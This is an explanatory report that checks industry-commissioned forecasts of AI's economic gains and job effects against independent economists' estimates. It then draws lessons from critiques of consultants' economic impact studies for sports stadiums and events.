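Google and Microsoft have both hired Public First to estimate what AI could do for the British economy. Public First's *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023) put the potential value at over £400 billion by 2030. Google's *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK* (2023) qualifies the estimate with "under the right conditions". According to HRreview's *AI to boost UK economy by £400bn says Google report*, the estimate leaves out AI's impact on some jobs and businesses, so it is at least partly a gross figure. Google's UK head, Debbie Weinstein, gives the same sum in ITPro's *Google says UK needs policy step change to embrace its AI potential* and says the country needs "a comprehensive AI opportunity agenda" to realise it.

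The wording later changed from "over" to "up to". *Unlocking the £200 Billion AI Opportunity* (Stanton, 2025), published on Public First's website, gave a figure of "up to £400 billion" a year, half of it dependent on getting the workforce to use AI. The new version supported a Google and Public First project on AI training.

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) also arrives at about £400 billion for Britain, but as the total that off-the-shelf AI tools could add over a decade. BCG expects them to raise labour productivity by about 0.3 percentage points a year. After ten years, output would be roughly 3% higher, or about £90 billion a year in an economy of £3 trillion. Stanton's annual figure is more than four times as large. BCG earns a quarter of its revenue from AI work, but its *AI Productivity Model Methodology* builds on work by much more cautious economists, Acemoglu and those at the OECD.

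Microsoft's study, Public First's *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, is even more ambitious, forecasting that AI will raise GDP by £550 billion by 2035. Public First had GPT-4 judge whether AI could substantially speed up each of more than 17,000 combinations of tasks and occupations. It then weighted the results by each occupation's share of wages and assumed that AI would spread along a 20-year S-curve starting in 2022. The consultancy calls the result a "plausible central estimate", provided that Britain puts the right conditions in place. However, it credits the £550 billion to AI and cloud computing together in one passage and to AI alone in another. Its recommendations include removing planning barriers and speeding up power connections for data centres. Microsoft had recently committed £2.5 billion to building data centres in Britain.

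For the EU, Google hired a different firm, Implement Consulting Group. Its report, *The economic opportunity of AI in the EU* (2024), forecasts that generative AI could add €1.2–1.4 trillion, or 8% of GDP, in ten years if companies adopt it widely. Implement used a method developed at Goldman Sachs and assumed that every displaced worker would find another job within the decade. If displaced workers don't find new jobs, Implement expects a gain of only 5%.

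Implement's headline gain of 8% comes from its estimate that generative AI raises productivity growth by an average of 0.8 percentage points a year. Later in the study, Implement estimates that companies spending money on generative AI will spend less on other information technology, which cancels 0.45 points. It subtracts another 0.15 points because productivity growth was already slowing. This leaves 0.2 points a year, enough to raise growth in the euro area from 1.1% to 1.3%, and GDP by about 2% after ten years. AI didn't cause the slowdown, so it arguably shouldn't count against AI. Without that deduction, the gain would be around 3.5%, still less than half of the headline, which leaves out the reduced spending on other technology.

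Google announced the larger number in *AI can boost growth and make Europe more competitive* (Brittin, 2024), which gave it as "8% in ten years" and called for urgent action. *Google* (Jackson, 2024), a report for TechRepublic, reported it as equivalent to 8% growth a year, about ten times Implement's forecast. Implement's recommendations include copyright rules that support innovation, fewer barriers to transatlantic digital trade and incentives to invest in computing power.

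All four of the main forecasts come with an estimate of what slower adoption would cost.

| Forecast | Headline gain | Slower case | Gain in that case | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, world, 2030 | $15.7 trillion | Adoption takes ten years longer | $11.2 trillion | 29% |
| Microsoft and Tech Council, Australia, 2030 | A$115 billion a year | Slowest of three paths | A$45 billion a year | 61% |
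| Public First for Microsoft, UK, 2035 | £550 billion | Full adoption takes five years longer | About £400 billion | 27% |
| Implement for Google, EU, after ten years | 8% of GDP | Adoption comes five years late | 2% of GDP | 75% |

Such estimates are useful in lobbying because companies can use them to tell governments how much a delay would cost. But they don't show that a tax incentive or a looser copyright rule would prevent the delay. The estimated loss also varies widely between models. A five-year delay reduces the gain by about a quarter in Public First's calculation and three-quarters in Implement's, partly because Implement measures the gain when AI is still spreading quickly.

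### How much time AI saves

By late 2025 developers could also cite evidence from people using their products. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI surveyed 9,000 workers at 100 companies, who reported that ChatGPT saved them 40 to 60 minutes a day, or 8–12% of an eight-hour day. Three-quarters said that AI had improved the speed or quality of their work. These are the workers' own estimates, and people often misjudge how long a task would have taken them by another method.

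Anthropic examined 100,000 conversations with Claude and estimated that AI had cut the average task from 90 minutes to 18, a saving of 80%. The 90 minutes was Claude's estimate of how long a person would need. Anthropic warned that the result might overstate the gains because it could not see any time users spent on the task outside the chat. If they spent another 30 minutes checking and correcting Claude's work, for example, the task would take 48 minutes and the saving would be 47%.

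Neither company showed that employers produced more as a result. An accountant who finishes a report an hour early may start another one, check the finished one more carefully or go home. Only starting another report is likely to raise measured output. The time savings are good evidence that many people find AI useful, but they are a weak basis for forecasting GDP.

In Public First's 2026 study for Google, advanced AI users say they save 7.7 hours a week across work and home, compared with 2.7 for beginners. They are also more likely to report a promotion or a pay rise, even after Public First allows for age, education, sector and several other differences. Public First says these are associations, not effects of AI. That caution is right, because ambitious people may both learn AI quickly and win promotions.

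However, Public First overstates the differences. It writes that advanced users are 157% more likely to feel they are progressing in their careers, but that figure is the increase in the odds, not the probability. Suppose half of the other workers feel they are progressing, which is odds of one to one. Raising those odds by 157% gives 2.57 to one, a probability of 72%. Advanced users would then be 44% more likely to feel this way.

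### Warnings of job losses

The best-known warning from inside the industry came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in an interview that Axios published on 28 May 2025. In Axios's paraphrase, he warned that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He argued that developers have a duty to be honest about what is coming, though such a warning also advertises how capable their products are.

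Amodei repeated the claim about entry-level jobs, with the same horizon, in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Counting from the interview, the five years end in May 2030. The claim is hard to test because it says "could" and doesn't define "entry-level", but the unemployment forecast can be checked against the rates governments publish every month. The American rate was a little over 4% at the time of the interview. A rise to 10–20% would add roughly 10 to 27 million people to the number of unemployed Americans.

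The extreme scenario in Anthropic's 2026 paper is nearly as severe as Amodei's range. But Korinek and colleagues don't estimate how likely their scenario is, whereas Amodei presented his range as a real prospect that the public should prepare for.

Economists at Goldman Sachs have given smaller figures and revised them twice. Lichtenberg (2026) traces the changes in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. In August 2025, Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong estimated that AI could displace 6–7% of American workers if companies adopted it widely, with a range of 3–14%. By June 2026, when Briggs discussed the forecast on a Goldman podcast, it had risen to roughly 9%, or 15 million people over ten years. He initially said they would be "reallocated to new positions". In a note on 22 October 2026, he wrote that up to 9% could be "displaced during the AI transition", and that slower hiring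 would reduce employment by another 3%.

Goldman assumed throughout that AI would eventually raise productivity by 15%, so the higher estimate must come from a change in its view of how many workers lose their jobs for a given productivity gain. The increase is also small compared with the uncertainty, since 9% is well inside the range that Briggs and Dong had already given.

The change from "reallocated" to "displaced" makes the forecast sound worse, but the same person can be both. A clerk who loses a job to AI in March and starts another in September has been displaced and then reallocated.

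This is also why Goldman's 9% is much less alarming than a 9% unemployment rate would be. If the 15 million workers lost their jobs evenly over ten years and each took six months to find another, about 750,000 of them would be unemployed at any one time, or less than half of 1% of the workforce. But Lichtenberg quotes Briggs as predicting that most of the losses will come in recessions, when new jobs are hardest to find.

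## Independent estimates, and how far the commissioned ones differ from them

Google's consultants expect AI to add 8% to Europe's GDP within ten years, and PwC expected it to add up to 14% to the world's by 2030. To judge whether these forecasts are large, we can compare them with one that Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, published that year in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. His calculation is short enough to check by hand, and many later forecasters have started from his method, though his inputs describe the AI of 2023.

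### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu used a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result that relates cost savings in one activity to productivity across the economy. If baking makes up 1% of the economy and bakers cut their costs by 10%, productivity in the whole economy rises by about 0.1%. So Acemoglu needed to know how much of the economy would use AI and how much AI would reduce costs there.

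He began with ratings of how much of each task a language model could do, made by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a team that included OpenAI researchers. He estimated that tasks exposed to AI produce 20% of American GDP. He expected 23% of those tasks, accounting for 4.6% of GDP, to be worth automating within ten years.

He estimated the savings by averaging the results of two experiments. In one, ChatGPT made professionals 40% faster at writing, and in the other, an AI assistant helped customer-service staff complete 14% more work. The average is 27%, but wages are only 53.5% of the cost of these tasks, so a 27% saving on labour cuts the total cost by 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

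The 0.66% is the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) over the whole ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Output per worker should rise a little faster, because companies tend to invest more when productivity improves. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, put Acemoglu's figure for labour productivity at 0.1 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought 0.66% was probably too high, because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn and he expected smaller savings on harder ones. Allowing for this reduced his estimate to less than 0.53%.

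Other researchers have since questioned Acemoglu's inputs, though their corrections don't all move his estimate in the same direction. Alexander Arnon of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania research group that analyses the effects of economic policy, argues in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) that the 20% figure for the exposed share of GDP comes partly from a misreading. Eloundou and colleagues had put tasks into five categories and given the categories evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. Acemoglu read the scores as percentages, so he took 0.5 to mean that AI could do half of a task, when it meant 50–90%, and he left those tasks out. When Arnon included them and gave more weight to the next category up, the exposed share rose to 40%. That change alone would double Acemoglu's result to about 1.3%.

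The 23% is also a weak input because it comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. A company often has to build a vision system for one particular use, whereas it can rent a language model and use it for many jobs.

The 27% may be too high. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, combined 1,161 estimates from 41 studies and found an average gain of 17% per task. Striking results are more likely to get published, and one of their corrections for this lowered the average to 7.4%. Using 17% instead of 27% would lower Acemoglu's estimate to 0.42%, and also using Arnon's 40% exposure would bring it to 0.84%.

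None of these corrections addresses the objection in *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the calculation leaves out the most important ways AI could affect growth. If AI speeds up research, it could keep raising productivity year after year, and the critic argues that even fairly mild changes in how scientists work could double the rate of productivity growth. Acemoglu's formula has no term for this. The objection is sound, but it doesn't give a better forecast, because nobody yet knows how much or how soon speeding up research would raise GDP.

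### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Arnon used Acemoglu's formula and added a timetable for adoption, based on earlier technologies such as the internet and cloud computing. He assumed that AI initially saves 25% of labour costs where companies use it, and that this saving rises to 40% over the coming decades. He expected the affected share of GDP to grow from just under 10% to about 15%, partly because the most exposed industries are growing faster than the rest. In his projection, AI makes GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. It adds 0.01 percentage points to annual growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and about 0.2 at its peak in 2032. His result depends mainly on the exposed share and on the 23% figure he kept from Acemoglu. Arnon warns that he leaves out new products, changes in quality and any effect on innovation.

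Filippucci and his co-authors work at the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries. For each G7 economy, they combined the gain when a worker uses AI (30%, from the three most precise studies), the exposure of each industry, and the share of companies that might use AI in their core business by 2034. They considered three adoption paths, modelled on electricity, on computers and the internet, and on mobile phones. For the United States and Britain, AI adds 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth on the slowest path and 1.3 on the fastest. Italy and Japan gain only 0.2–0.8 points, because they have fewer of the industries that AI affects most and their companies adopt it more slowly.

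The OECD estimates therefore depend heavily on how fast companies adopt AI and on what counts as adoption. The OECD economists don't count a company whose staff occasionally use a chatbot to draft an email. An official survey found that 25% of British companies had adopted some form of AI by January 2026, up from 16% a year earlier, according to the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Public First, polling for Google, found that 73% of British workers were using it. Both figures can be right, but a forecaster who put 73% into the OECD's formula would get a much larger gain than the method justifies.

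In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents forecast the American economy first without assuming a particular pace of AI progress, and then for slow, moderate and rapid progress in turn.

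The median economist expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year in 2025–29, but by only 2.0% if AI progress was slow. The 0.5-point difference roughly measures the growth they expected from AI beyond the slow case. In the rapid case, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, they expected 3.3%. This figure is low for such an extreme case because they assumed AI would take time to spread through the economy. They often pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to affect productivity.

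Few of the invited economists took part in the survey, though Karger and colleagues weighted the answers to allow for differences in experience and location. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have drawn forecasts towards them. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, funded the survey. It also funds work on AI risk, which gives it some interest in the subject, but nothing like a developer's interest in large gains.

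Most other forecasters expected slower growth than the surveyed economists. Karger and colleagues compare the economists' 2.5% with nine other forecasts of American growth over the same years. Eight of them, including the Federal Reserve's, are between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the White House budget office's is 2.8%. One of the eight is from Goldman Sachs, whose researchers had suggested that AI could add 1.5 points a year to productivity growth. The bank's two figures are compatible if most of that boost comes after 2029, but quoting only the 1.5 points could give the impression that its ordinary forecast for the decade was higher than it was.

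### What the models of 2026 have overtaken

Acemoglu, Arnon and the OECD economists all relied on Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, which describe the language models of 2023. The OECD's "expanded" case adds only software built around the same models. Several of the savings estimates are just as old. Arnon's list includes studies of GPT-3.5 and of early versions of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant.

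These assumptions are now out of date. The early experiments mostly measured how much a chatbot or autocomplete tool helped someone who was still doing the work, but by late 2026 AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Arnon and Acemoglu gave no weight to tasks that AI could do less than half of, and many of those tasks must now belong in a higher category. Aghion and Bunel's 60% exposure figure looks less generous now than it did in 2024.

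Even the survey is becoming outdated. In its slow scenario for 2030, AI can handle half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. AI probably reached that level about four years early, although the household robots in the same scenario have not arrived. However, economists don't necessarily change their growth forecasts when AI improves. A separate panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely than the survey's respondents had, but its economic forecasts were much the same.

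The adoption estimates have held up better than the capability estimates, because companies still have to reorganise around a better model. The independent figures probably understate what AI can do, but they don't necessarily understate its effect on GDP by the same proportion.

### Putting the forecasts on one scale

The forecasts use different units, so comparing them requires some arithmetic. PwC's, for example, gave both a baseline and a total. Its baseline grows from $75 trillion in 2016 to $114 trillion in 2030, or 3.04% a year. Adding the $15.7 trillion from AI makes $129.7 trillion in 2030, or 3.99% a year. AI's contribution is the difference, 0.95 percentage points a year.

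The annual rate depends on when the gain begins. If AI added nothing until 2022, the same $15.7 trillion would have to arrive in eight years, at about 1.6 percentage points a year. In the table, each period starts in the forecast's base year or roughly at the assumed start of adoption. Where a forecast gives only a sum of money, the conversion divides it by recent GDP (about £3 trillion for Britain and A$2.7 trillion for Australia). This slightly overstates the growth rate because both economies will be larger by the forecast date.

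| Estimate | Source's position | As published | Converted | Assumptions that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, US | Independent | TFP 0.66% higher after ten years | About 0.1 points of growth a year | 20% of GDP exposed; 23% of that worth automating |
| Arnon, US | Independent | GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 | 0.15 points a year, 2025–35 | 40% of GDP exposed; 23% of that worth automating |
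| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, US | Independent | Growth of 2.5%, or 2.0% with slow AI progress | 0.5 points a year, 2025–29 | Slow diffusion |
| Filippucci and colleagues, US and UK | Independent | 0.4–1.3 points a year | The same, over ten years | Speed of adoption; 2023 capabilities |
| Aghion and Bunel | Independent | TFP 6.8% higher after ten years | About 1 point a year | 60% of GDP exposed; half of that worth automating |
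| BCG, UK | Interested party | 0.3 points a year | The same, over ten years | Off-the-shelf tools only |
| Microsoft and Tech Council, Australia | Interested party | A$115 billion a year by 2030 | 0.6 points a year, 2023–30 | Fastest of three adoption paths |
| Implement for Google, EU | Interested party | GDP 8% higher after ten years | 0.8 points a year | No offsetting cuts in other technology spending |
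| PwC, world | Interested party | GDP up to 14% higher in 2030 | 0.95 points a year, 2016–30 | Value of better products |
| Public First for Microsoft, UK | Interested party | £550 billion by 2035 | 1.3 points a year, 2022–35 | GPT-4's ratings of tasks; 20-year adoption |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | Interested party | 1.5 points a year | The same, over ten years | Wide adoption; savings from studies of older AI |
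| Public First for Google, UK | Interested party | Over £400 billion by 2030 | 1.8 points a year, 2023–30 | "Right conditions"; some losses left out |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, US | Independent | 61.0% of adults in the labour force in 2030, or 61.5% with slow AI progress | Labour force 0.8% smaller by 2030 | Most displaced workers find other jobs |
| Goldman Sachs (2026), US | Interested party | Up to 9% of workers displaced over ten years | 9% displaced by about 2036 | Wide adoption |
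| Dario Amodei, US | Interested party | Unemployment of 10–20% within one to five years | A further 6–16% of the labour force unemployed by May 2030 | Very fast adoption |

The growth figures are still not perfectly comparable, because some measure output per worker, which matches GDP growth only if hours worked stay the same. Korinek and colleagues don't present their three scenarios as forecasts, so the table leaves them out. The scenarios would convert to 0.4, 2.1 and 7.3 points a year.

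The interested parties' growth estimates are generally higher. Their median is about 0.95 percentage points a year, compared with about 0.5 for the independent estimates, using the midpoint of the OECD range. But most of the headline figures in the commissioned reports describe a favourable case, while the OECD economists published their slow and fast cases together. The slowest Australian case works out to about 0.2 points a year, and Implement's estimate after its own deductions is also 0.2. Both are near the bottom of the independent range.

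Using the OECD's range, the UK government estimates that AI could add £55–140 billion to the British economy in 2030. Public First's forecast for Google can be compared directly because it covers the same country and year. It is over £400 billion, roughly three to seven times as much. This is the clearest case of a commissioned forecast that exceeds what independent economists consider likely even with rapid adoption.

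### Jobs

Job forecasts are harder to compare, because most measure different things. Karger and colleagues asked about labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The median economist expected 61.0% at the start of 2030, but 61.5% with slow AI progress and 59.3% with rapid progress. That gap of 2.2 percentage points is about six million of America's 270 million adults, and would make the labour force 3.6% smaller in the rapid case than in the slow one. By 2050 the gap is 4.2 points, which Karger and colleagues translate into roughly 10 million lost jobs.

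Goldman's 9% isn't comparable with these numbers, because it includes people who soon find other jobs. Displaced workers lower the participation rate only if they stop looking for work, so a fair conversion would require knowing how many do.

Amodei's unemployment forecast is easier to compare with the survey, because both use the same statistic for nearly the same date. The median economist expected unemployment of 5% in 2030, or 6% if AI progress was rapid. For workers aged 20 to 24, the closest group to Amodei's entry-level employees, the figures were 9.5% and 11%. The economists were far from certain, and their combined forecasts for overall unemployment had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Even the lower end of Amodei's 10–20% is about two standard deviations above their central figure, which puts his forecast well outside the mainstream, though few would call it impossible.

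Amodei's view isn't typical of the AI industry either. The AI company staff and policy specialists in the survey expected unemployment of 8% in 2050 under rapid progress, two percentage points more than the economists did but below his range. Their median forecast for GDP growth in 2025–29 was 2.5%, the same as the economists'. The two groups' growth forecasts differed much only in the long run under rapid progress, with the AI group expecting 5.3% a year in the late 2040s and the economists 3.5%.

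CVL Economics' estimate of 203,800 disrupted entertainment jobs and PwC's estimate of 326 million "impacted" jobs cannot fairly be converted for comparison with the independent estimates, because neither is a count of jobs lost.

### Creators' income

Independent estimates of creators' losses are scarce, and even the UK government's March 2026 assessment of options for copyright and AI doesn't include one. A 2025 law required the government to assess how four options, ranging from stronger copyright to a broad exception that would let developers train on protected works, would affect copyright owners, AI developers and AI users. The government acknowledges that AI could take a growing share of the value that creators have traditionally earned. But it gives no monetary costs or benefits for any option, and no longer names a preferred one, because the evidence is changing so quickly.

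Besides the £55–140 billion from wider use of AI, it suggests that the British AI sector could contribute £20–90 billion in 2030. It gives figures for these gains but not for the losses mainly because of the available data, so the lack of figures doesn't show that the losses are speculative. Economists have a standard formula for productivity, but the market for licensing works to AI developers has barely begun. The government has commissioned research on that market.

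Official statistics on the creative industries are too broad to show what happens to musicians' income. They put the sector's output at £146 billion in 2024, but 42% of that comes from software and computer services, which include AI developers. Musicians could lose a quarter of their income while the sector as a whole kept growing.

Exposure measures don't help much either. Arnon estimates that AI could do 45.8% of the tasks in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media jobs. If 23% of those tasks were worth automating, that would be about a tenth of the work in these jobs. This figure is a poor check on the 24% loss that PMP Strategy forecasts for music creators, because composers earn royalties when people use their music, and an AI track can take a composer's place on a playlist without automating any part of composing. The societies' estimates of 21–27% therefore have no independent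 benchmark, and they may be too high or too low.

### How far independent economists disagree

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence open letter. They warned that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). They named large-scale job displacement among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the letter, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, so the letter wasn't purely independent.

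Acemoglu signed the letter too. Fortune (2026) reports that Brynjolfsson had earlier said he was puzzled by many of Acemoglu's projections on AI and productivity. Both could sign the letter because it describes what AI "may" and "could" do without giving a growth rate or a probability. Acemoglu said he supported it as a call to redirect AI so that it benefits workers and society. Someone can hold that view while expecting very small productivity gains, since a technology can displace people without making the economy much richer.

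Economists were also divided about jobs. A month before the letter, the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists about AI's net effect on employment. Eight expected no change, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

Karger and colleagues found that the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 differed more because of disagreement over what a given level of AI would do to the economy than over how fast AI would improve. Cunningham has argued the opposite, that such disagreements are mostly about the speed of improvement. Differences over economic effects accounted for 16.1% of the variance in the forecasts, differences over the speed of improvement for only 0.3%, and each economist's own uncertainty for nearly all the rest. Some economists may have pictured more capable AI than others within the same scenario, which would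 make the 16.1% too high, but the gap is wide enough that the conclusion probably holds.

The independent growth estimates in the table run from about 0.1 to 1.3 points a year. Adding the interested parties' figures raises the top to 1.8 and leaves the bottom unchanged. So the estimates from economists with no direct stake in the answer cover about 70% of the full range. Several of these economists used the same exposure ratings, so their estimates aren't fully independent of one another and might have differed even more without that shared input.

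## What economists learned from stadium and event forecasts

Forecasts for sports stadiums and big events have a much longer record than forecasts about AI. For decades, team owners, leagues and organising committees have paid consultants to estimate what a stadium or tournament will bring to a city. Since the late 1980s, economists have checked many of these estimates against what happened.

The sponsors usually want public money and often get it. American governments have committed $35 billion since 1970 to new venues for the four major leagues, according to *The Economics of Stadium Subsidies* (Bradbury, Coates and Humphreys, 2023).

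### How an impact study works

An economic impact study estimates how much an event or a stadium adds to the local economy. Consultants estimate how many people will come, how many days they will stay and how much they will spend each day. They then scale up the total by a multiplier to include later rounds of spending. *A review of economic impact studies on sporting events* (Lee, 2001) lists the formulas that some visitor bureaus use. Waterloo's bureau multiplied the number of visitors by the number of days, then by $100, then by 2.5. For 10,000 visitors staying two days, the formula gives $5 million.

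The idea behind the multiplier is sound. When a visitor pays a hotel $100, the hotel pays its staff and suppliers, who spend some of that money in local shops. The rest leaves the area as taxes, savings, profits for distant owners or payments to suppliers elsewhere. If 40 cents of every dollar stay in the area in each round of spending, the $100 becomes 100 + 40 + 16 + 6.40 and so on, for a total of about $167, or a multiplier of 1.67. A multiplier of 2.5 requires 60 cents of every dollar to stay in each round.

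For larger studies, consultants usually take the multiplier from an input–output model, a table of how much each industry in a region buys from the others. They also use the model to convert spending into income and jobs. In one of his own studies, John Crompton of Texas A&M University found that $1 million of outside spending on food and drink would support 81 full-time jobs. Crompton (1995) points out in *Economic Impact Analysis of Sports Facilities and Events* that each of those jobs would pay only about $12,350 a year. A one-off event may create few of these jobs, because employers can give their existing staff extra hours for a few days. Interviews with transport companies after an early Adelaide Grand Prix found virtually no new permanent jobs.

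### Why the totals come out too high

In 1992 the San Francisco Giants baseball team looked likely to move to a new stadium in San Jose. San Francisco's budget director could document a net gain to the city of only $3.1 million from having the team. San Jose's mayor, who wanted voters to approve $265 million for the stadium, said the team would bring in $50–150 million a year. Estimates can differ this much because they depend on what the forecaster chooses to count.

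Residents account for much of the spending at a local game. If a family spends $200 at the stadium instead of on a restaurant meal and a trip to the cinema, the city's economy gains nothing. Because of this substitution, economists generally advise consultants to leave residents' spending out of their estimates. Sponsors often dislike the small number that remains. Crompton describes how promoters began using "economic activity" and "economic surge" for totals that include spending by both residents and visitors.

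However, leaving out all spending by residents can understate an event's economic benefit. Cobb and Olberding found that nearly half of the local runners in a Cincinnati marathon would have entered a race in another city if Cincinnati hadn't held one. The marathon kept money in Cincinnati that these runners would have spent elsewhere, so some residents' spending does count as a gain.

Visitors' spending isn't all new either. Crompton calls visitors "time-switchers" if they would have come anyway but chose their dates to fit the event, and "casuals" if they were already in town for another reason. When he surveyed out-of-town visitors at an event in a large city, 27% were time-switchers, 43% were casuals, and only 30% had come because of the event. If all three groups spent the same amount, counting every visitor would more than triple the true figure. But the shares vary a great deal between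 events. In a survey at Denver Broncos football games, 91% said they had come to Denver to see the team play. Consultants therefore have to survey visitors at each event instead of using another event's results.

A survey at the event will also miss the people who stayed away because of it. Regular tourists and business travellers may avoid a city when its hotels are full or expensive, which economists call crowding out. According to KCUR's *Kansas City still expects 650,000 World Cup visitors* (2026), crowds put some visitors off during the 2023 NFL Draft.

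Often, much of the money spent on professional sport leaves the local economy. Ticket money may go to a league or an international federation, hotel profits to a national chain, and wages to players who live elsewhere. Siegfried and Zimbalist found that only 29% of NBA players lived in the city where they worked.

Consultants can also choose the wrong kind of multiplier. In one of Crompton's studies, each dollar that visitors spent on accommodation raised business sales in the city by $2 but residents' income by 56 cents. Residents care about their income, but the sales figure is larger and so more useful in a campaign.

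A subtler error is applying the wrong multiplier to visitors' spending. Suppose visitors spend $100, which directly creates $25 of local income and, after further rounds of spending, a total of $45. The proper income multiplier is 45 divided by 100, or 0.45. Some software also reports 45 divided by 25, or 1.8. A consultant who applies the 1.8 to the visitors' $100 will report $180 of income, four times the correct amount. Crompton quotes guidance that income multipliers for 90–95% of American counties lie between 0.4 and 0.8.

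Costs get much less attention than benefits. Judith Grant Long found that official figures for stadiums often omit land, infrastructure, municipal services and lost property taxes, which can add 25–40% to the public cost. Spending on a stadium also has an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the money. When consultants told Denver that a major league baseball team would be worth $16.5 million a year, a mayoral assistant was unimpressed because the city had just approved a convention centre with a forecast impact of $200 million.

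### A worked example

Suppose people spend $9 million at a weekend tournament. A consultant applies a multiplier of 2 and announces an impact of $18 million. An economist estimating the net effect starts from the same $9 million.

| Step | Amount left |
|---|---|
| All spending at the tournament | $9.0 million |
| Keep the 30% spent by outsiders | $2.7 million |
| Remove the third of this that would have come anyway | $1.8 million |
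| Remove the 40% that leaks away at once | $1.08 million |
| Apply a multiplier of 1.3 for later rounds | $1.4 million |

The announced figure is almost 13 times the net one. Reducing only the multiplier, from 2 to 1.3, would still give $11.7 million. Keeping the multiplier at 2 but making the other three corrections would give about $2.2 million. So in this example, what is counted matters much more than the multiplier.

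These assumptions aren't especially harsh, since the last two steps together turn each new dollar into 78 cents, close to the top of the range for American counties. But the result could be too low, because some residents might otherwise have spent their money on trips out of town. If that were true of a tenth of their $6.3 million, the net effect would rise by about $0.5 million, to $1.9 million. The city would still have to subtract its own costs, such as policing, from this gain.

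### Two checklists

Crompton's paper contains a list of eleven misapplications, which many later critics have used.

| Misapplication | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sales multiplier used in place of an income multiplier | The total includes turnover that never becomes residents' income |
| Misleading employment multiplier | Extra hours for existing staff appear as new jobs |
| Incremental multiplier used in place of a normal one | The consultant divides by direct income, not by visitors' spending |
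| Poorly defined area | For example, the consultant counts visitors to a city but benefits to a whole province |
| Local spectators included | Money that only moved within the area appears as new |
| Time-switchers and casuals included | Money that was coming anyway appears as new |
| "Fudged" multiplier | The consultant borrows or invents a figure without studying the local economy |
| Total benefits claimed instead of marginal ones | A government that paid a third of the cost takes credit for all the benefits |
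| Turnover confused with the multiplier | Officials claim multipliers of six or seven because a banknote changes hands that often |
| Opportunity costs omitted | Nobody asks what else the money could have done |
| Only benefits measured | Congestion, policing, damage and debt disappear |

Crompton found these errors in the published literature and in 20 unpublished studies, seven of them his own. He got the other 13 through personal contacts, so he doesn't estimate how common each error is. He acknowledges that practitioners dispute the point about marginal benefits, because a project might never go ahead without the public share. He thinks some of the errors are honest misunderstandings and others are deliberate. He also thinks the errors spread, because once one event's sponsors have counted residents, the next event's sponsors look less deserving if they don't.

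Crompton considers impact studies valuable when consultants do them honestly, and he doesn't want cities to abandon them, but he would rather cities used full cost–benefit analysis. In a later article, *Uses and abuses of IMPLAN in economic impact studies* (2019), he counted 25 ways of abusing IMPLAN, the input–output model that American consultants use most.

In 2016 Robert Wassmer of California State University, Sacramento, and two co-authors turned two decades of such criticism into 20 questions for officials who receive a consultant's report.

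| Subject | Questions | What to ask about the consultants' work |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and net benefits | 1–5 | Did they leave out casuals, time-switchers and residents who would have spent the money anyway? Did they allow for workers who merely changed jobs, residents who would have spent money outside the area, visitors who stayed away, and novelty that wears off? |
| Intangible benefits | 6–9 | Did they name specific benefits, such as civic pride? Did they survey residents about the value of those benefits, the importance of the team or event, and its rank among other local goals? |
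| Area | 10 | Did they estimate the effect on the places that pay the subsidy, and only on those? |
| Multiplier | 11–12 | Did they use an income multiplier and state its value? Did they give good reasons for it? |
| Property development | 13–15 | Did they include future building? Did they state how likely and how large it would be? Did they count activity that moved from another part of the same area? |
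| Costs | 16–17 | Did they set the benefits against the public costs? Did those include land, infrastructure, renovation, services and negotiation as well as construction? |
| Sensitivity | 18–20 | Did they recalculate the result with different shares of locals, casuals and time-switchers, different multipliers, and different assumptions about development? |

Wassmer and his co-authors applied the questions to five American studies, chosen for their differences in quality. The best, a report on San Jose's ice hockey arena, excluded spending by residents, casuals and time-switchers. The forecast for a Baltimore motor race excluded none of these. None of the five studies adjusted for workers who only moved from one job to another.

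The 20 questions expose omissions well, but a consultant could answer them all and still choose poor numbers. Some questions also matter more than others, and the three researchers advise officials to weight them differently.

### What happened after the stadiums opened

Economists can measure the net effect without surveying visitors. They compare the host city with similar cities that didn't hold the event, or compare its tax receipts with the amount expected from past trends. Suppose taxable sales rise by 6% in the host city in the month of the event and by 5% in comparable cities. The event's effect is then about 1%, or $20 million in a city with normal monthly sales of $2 billion.

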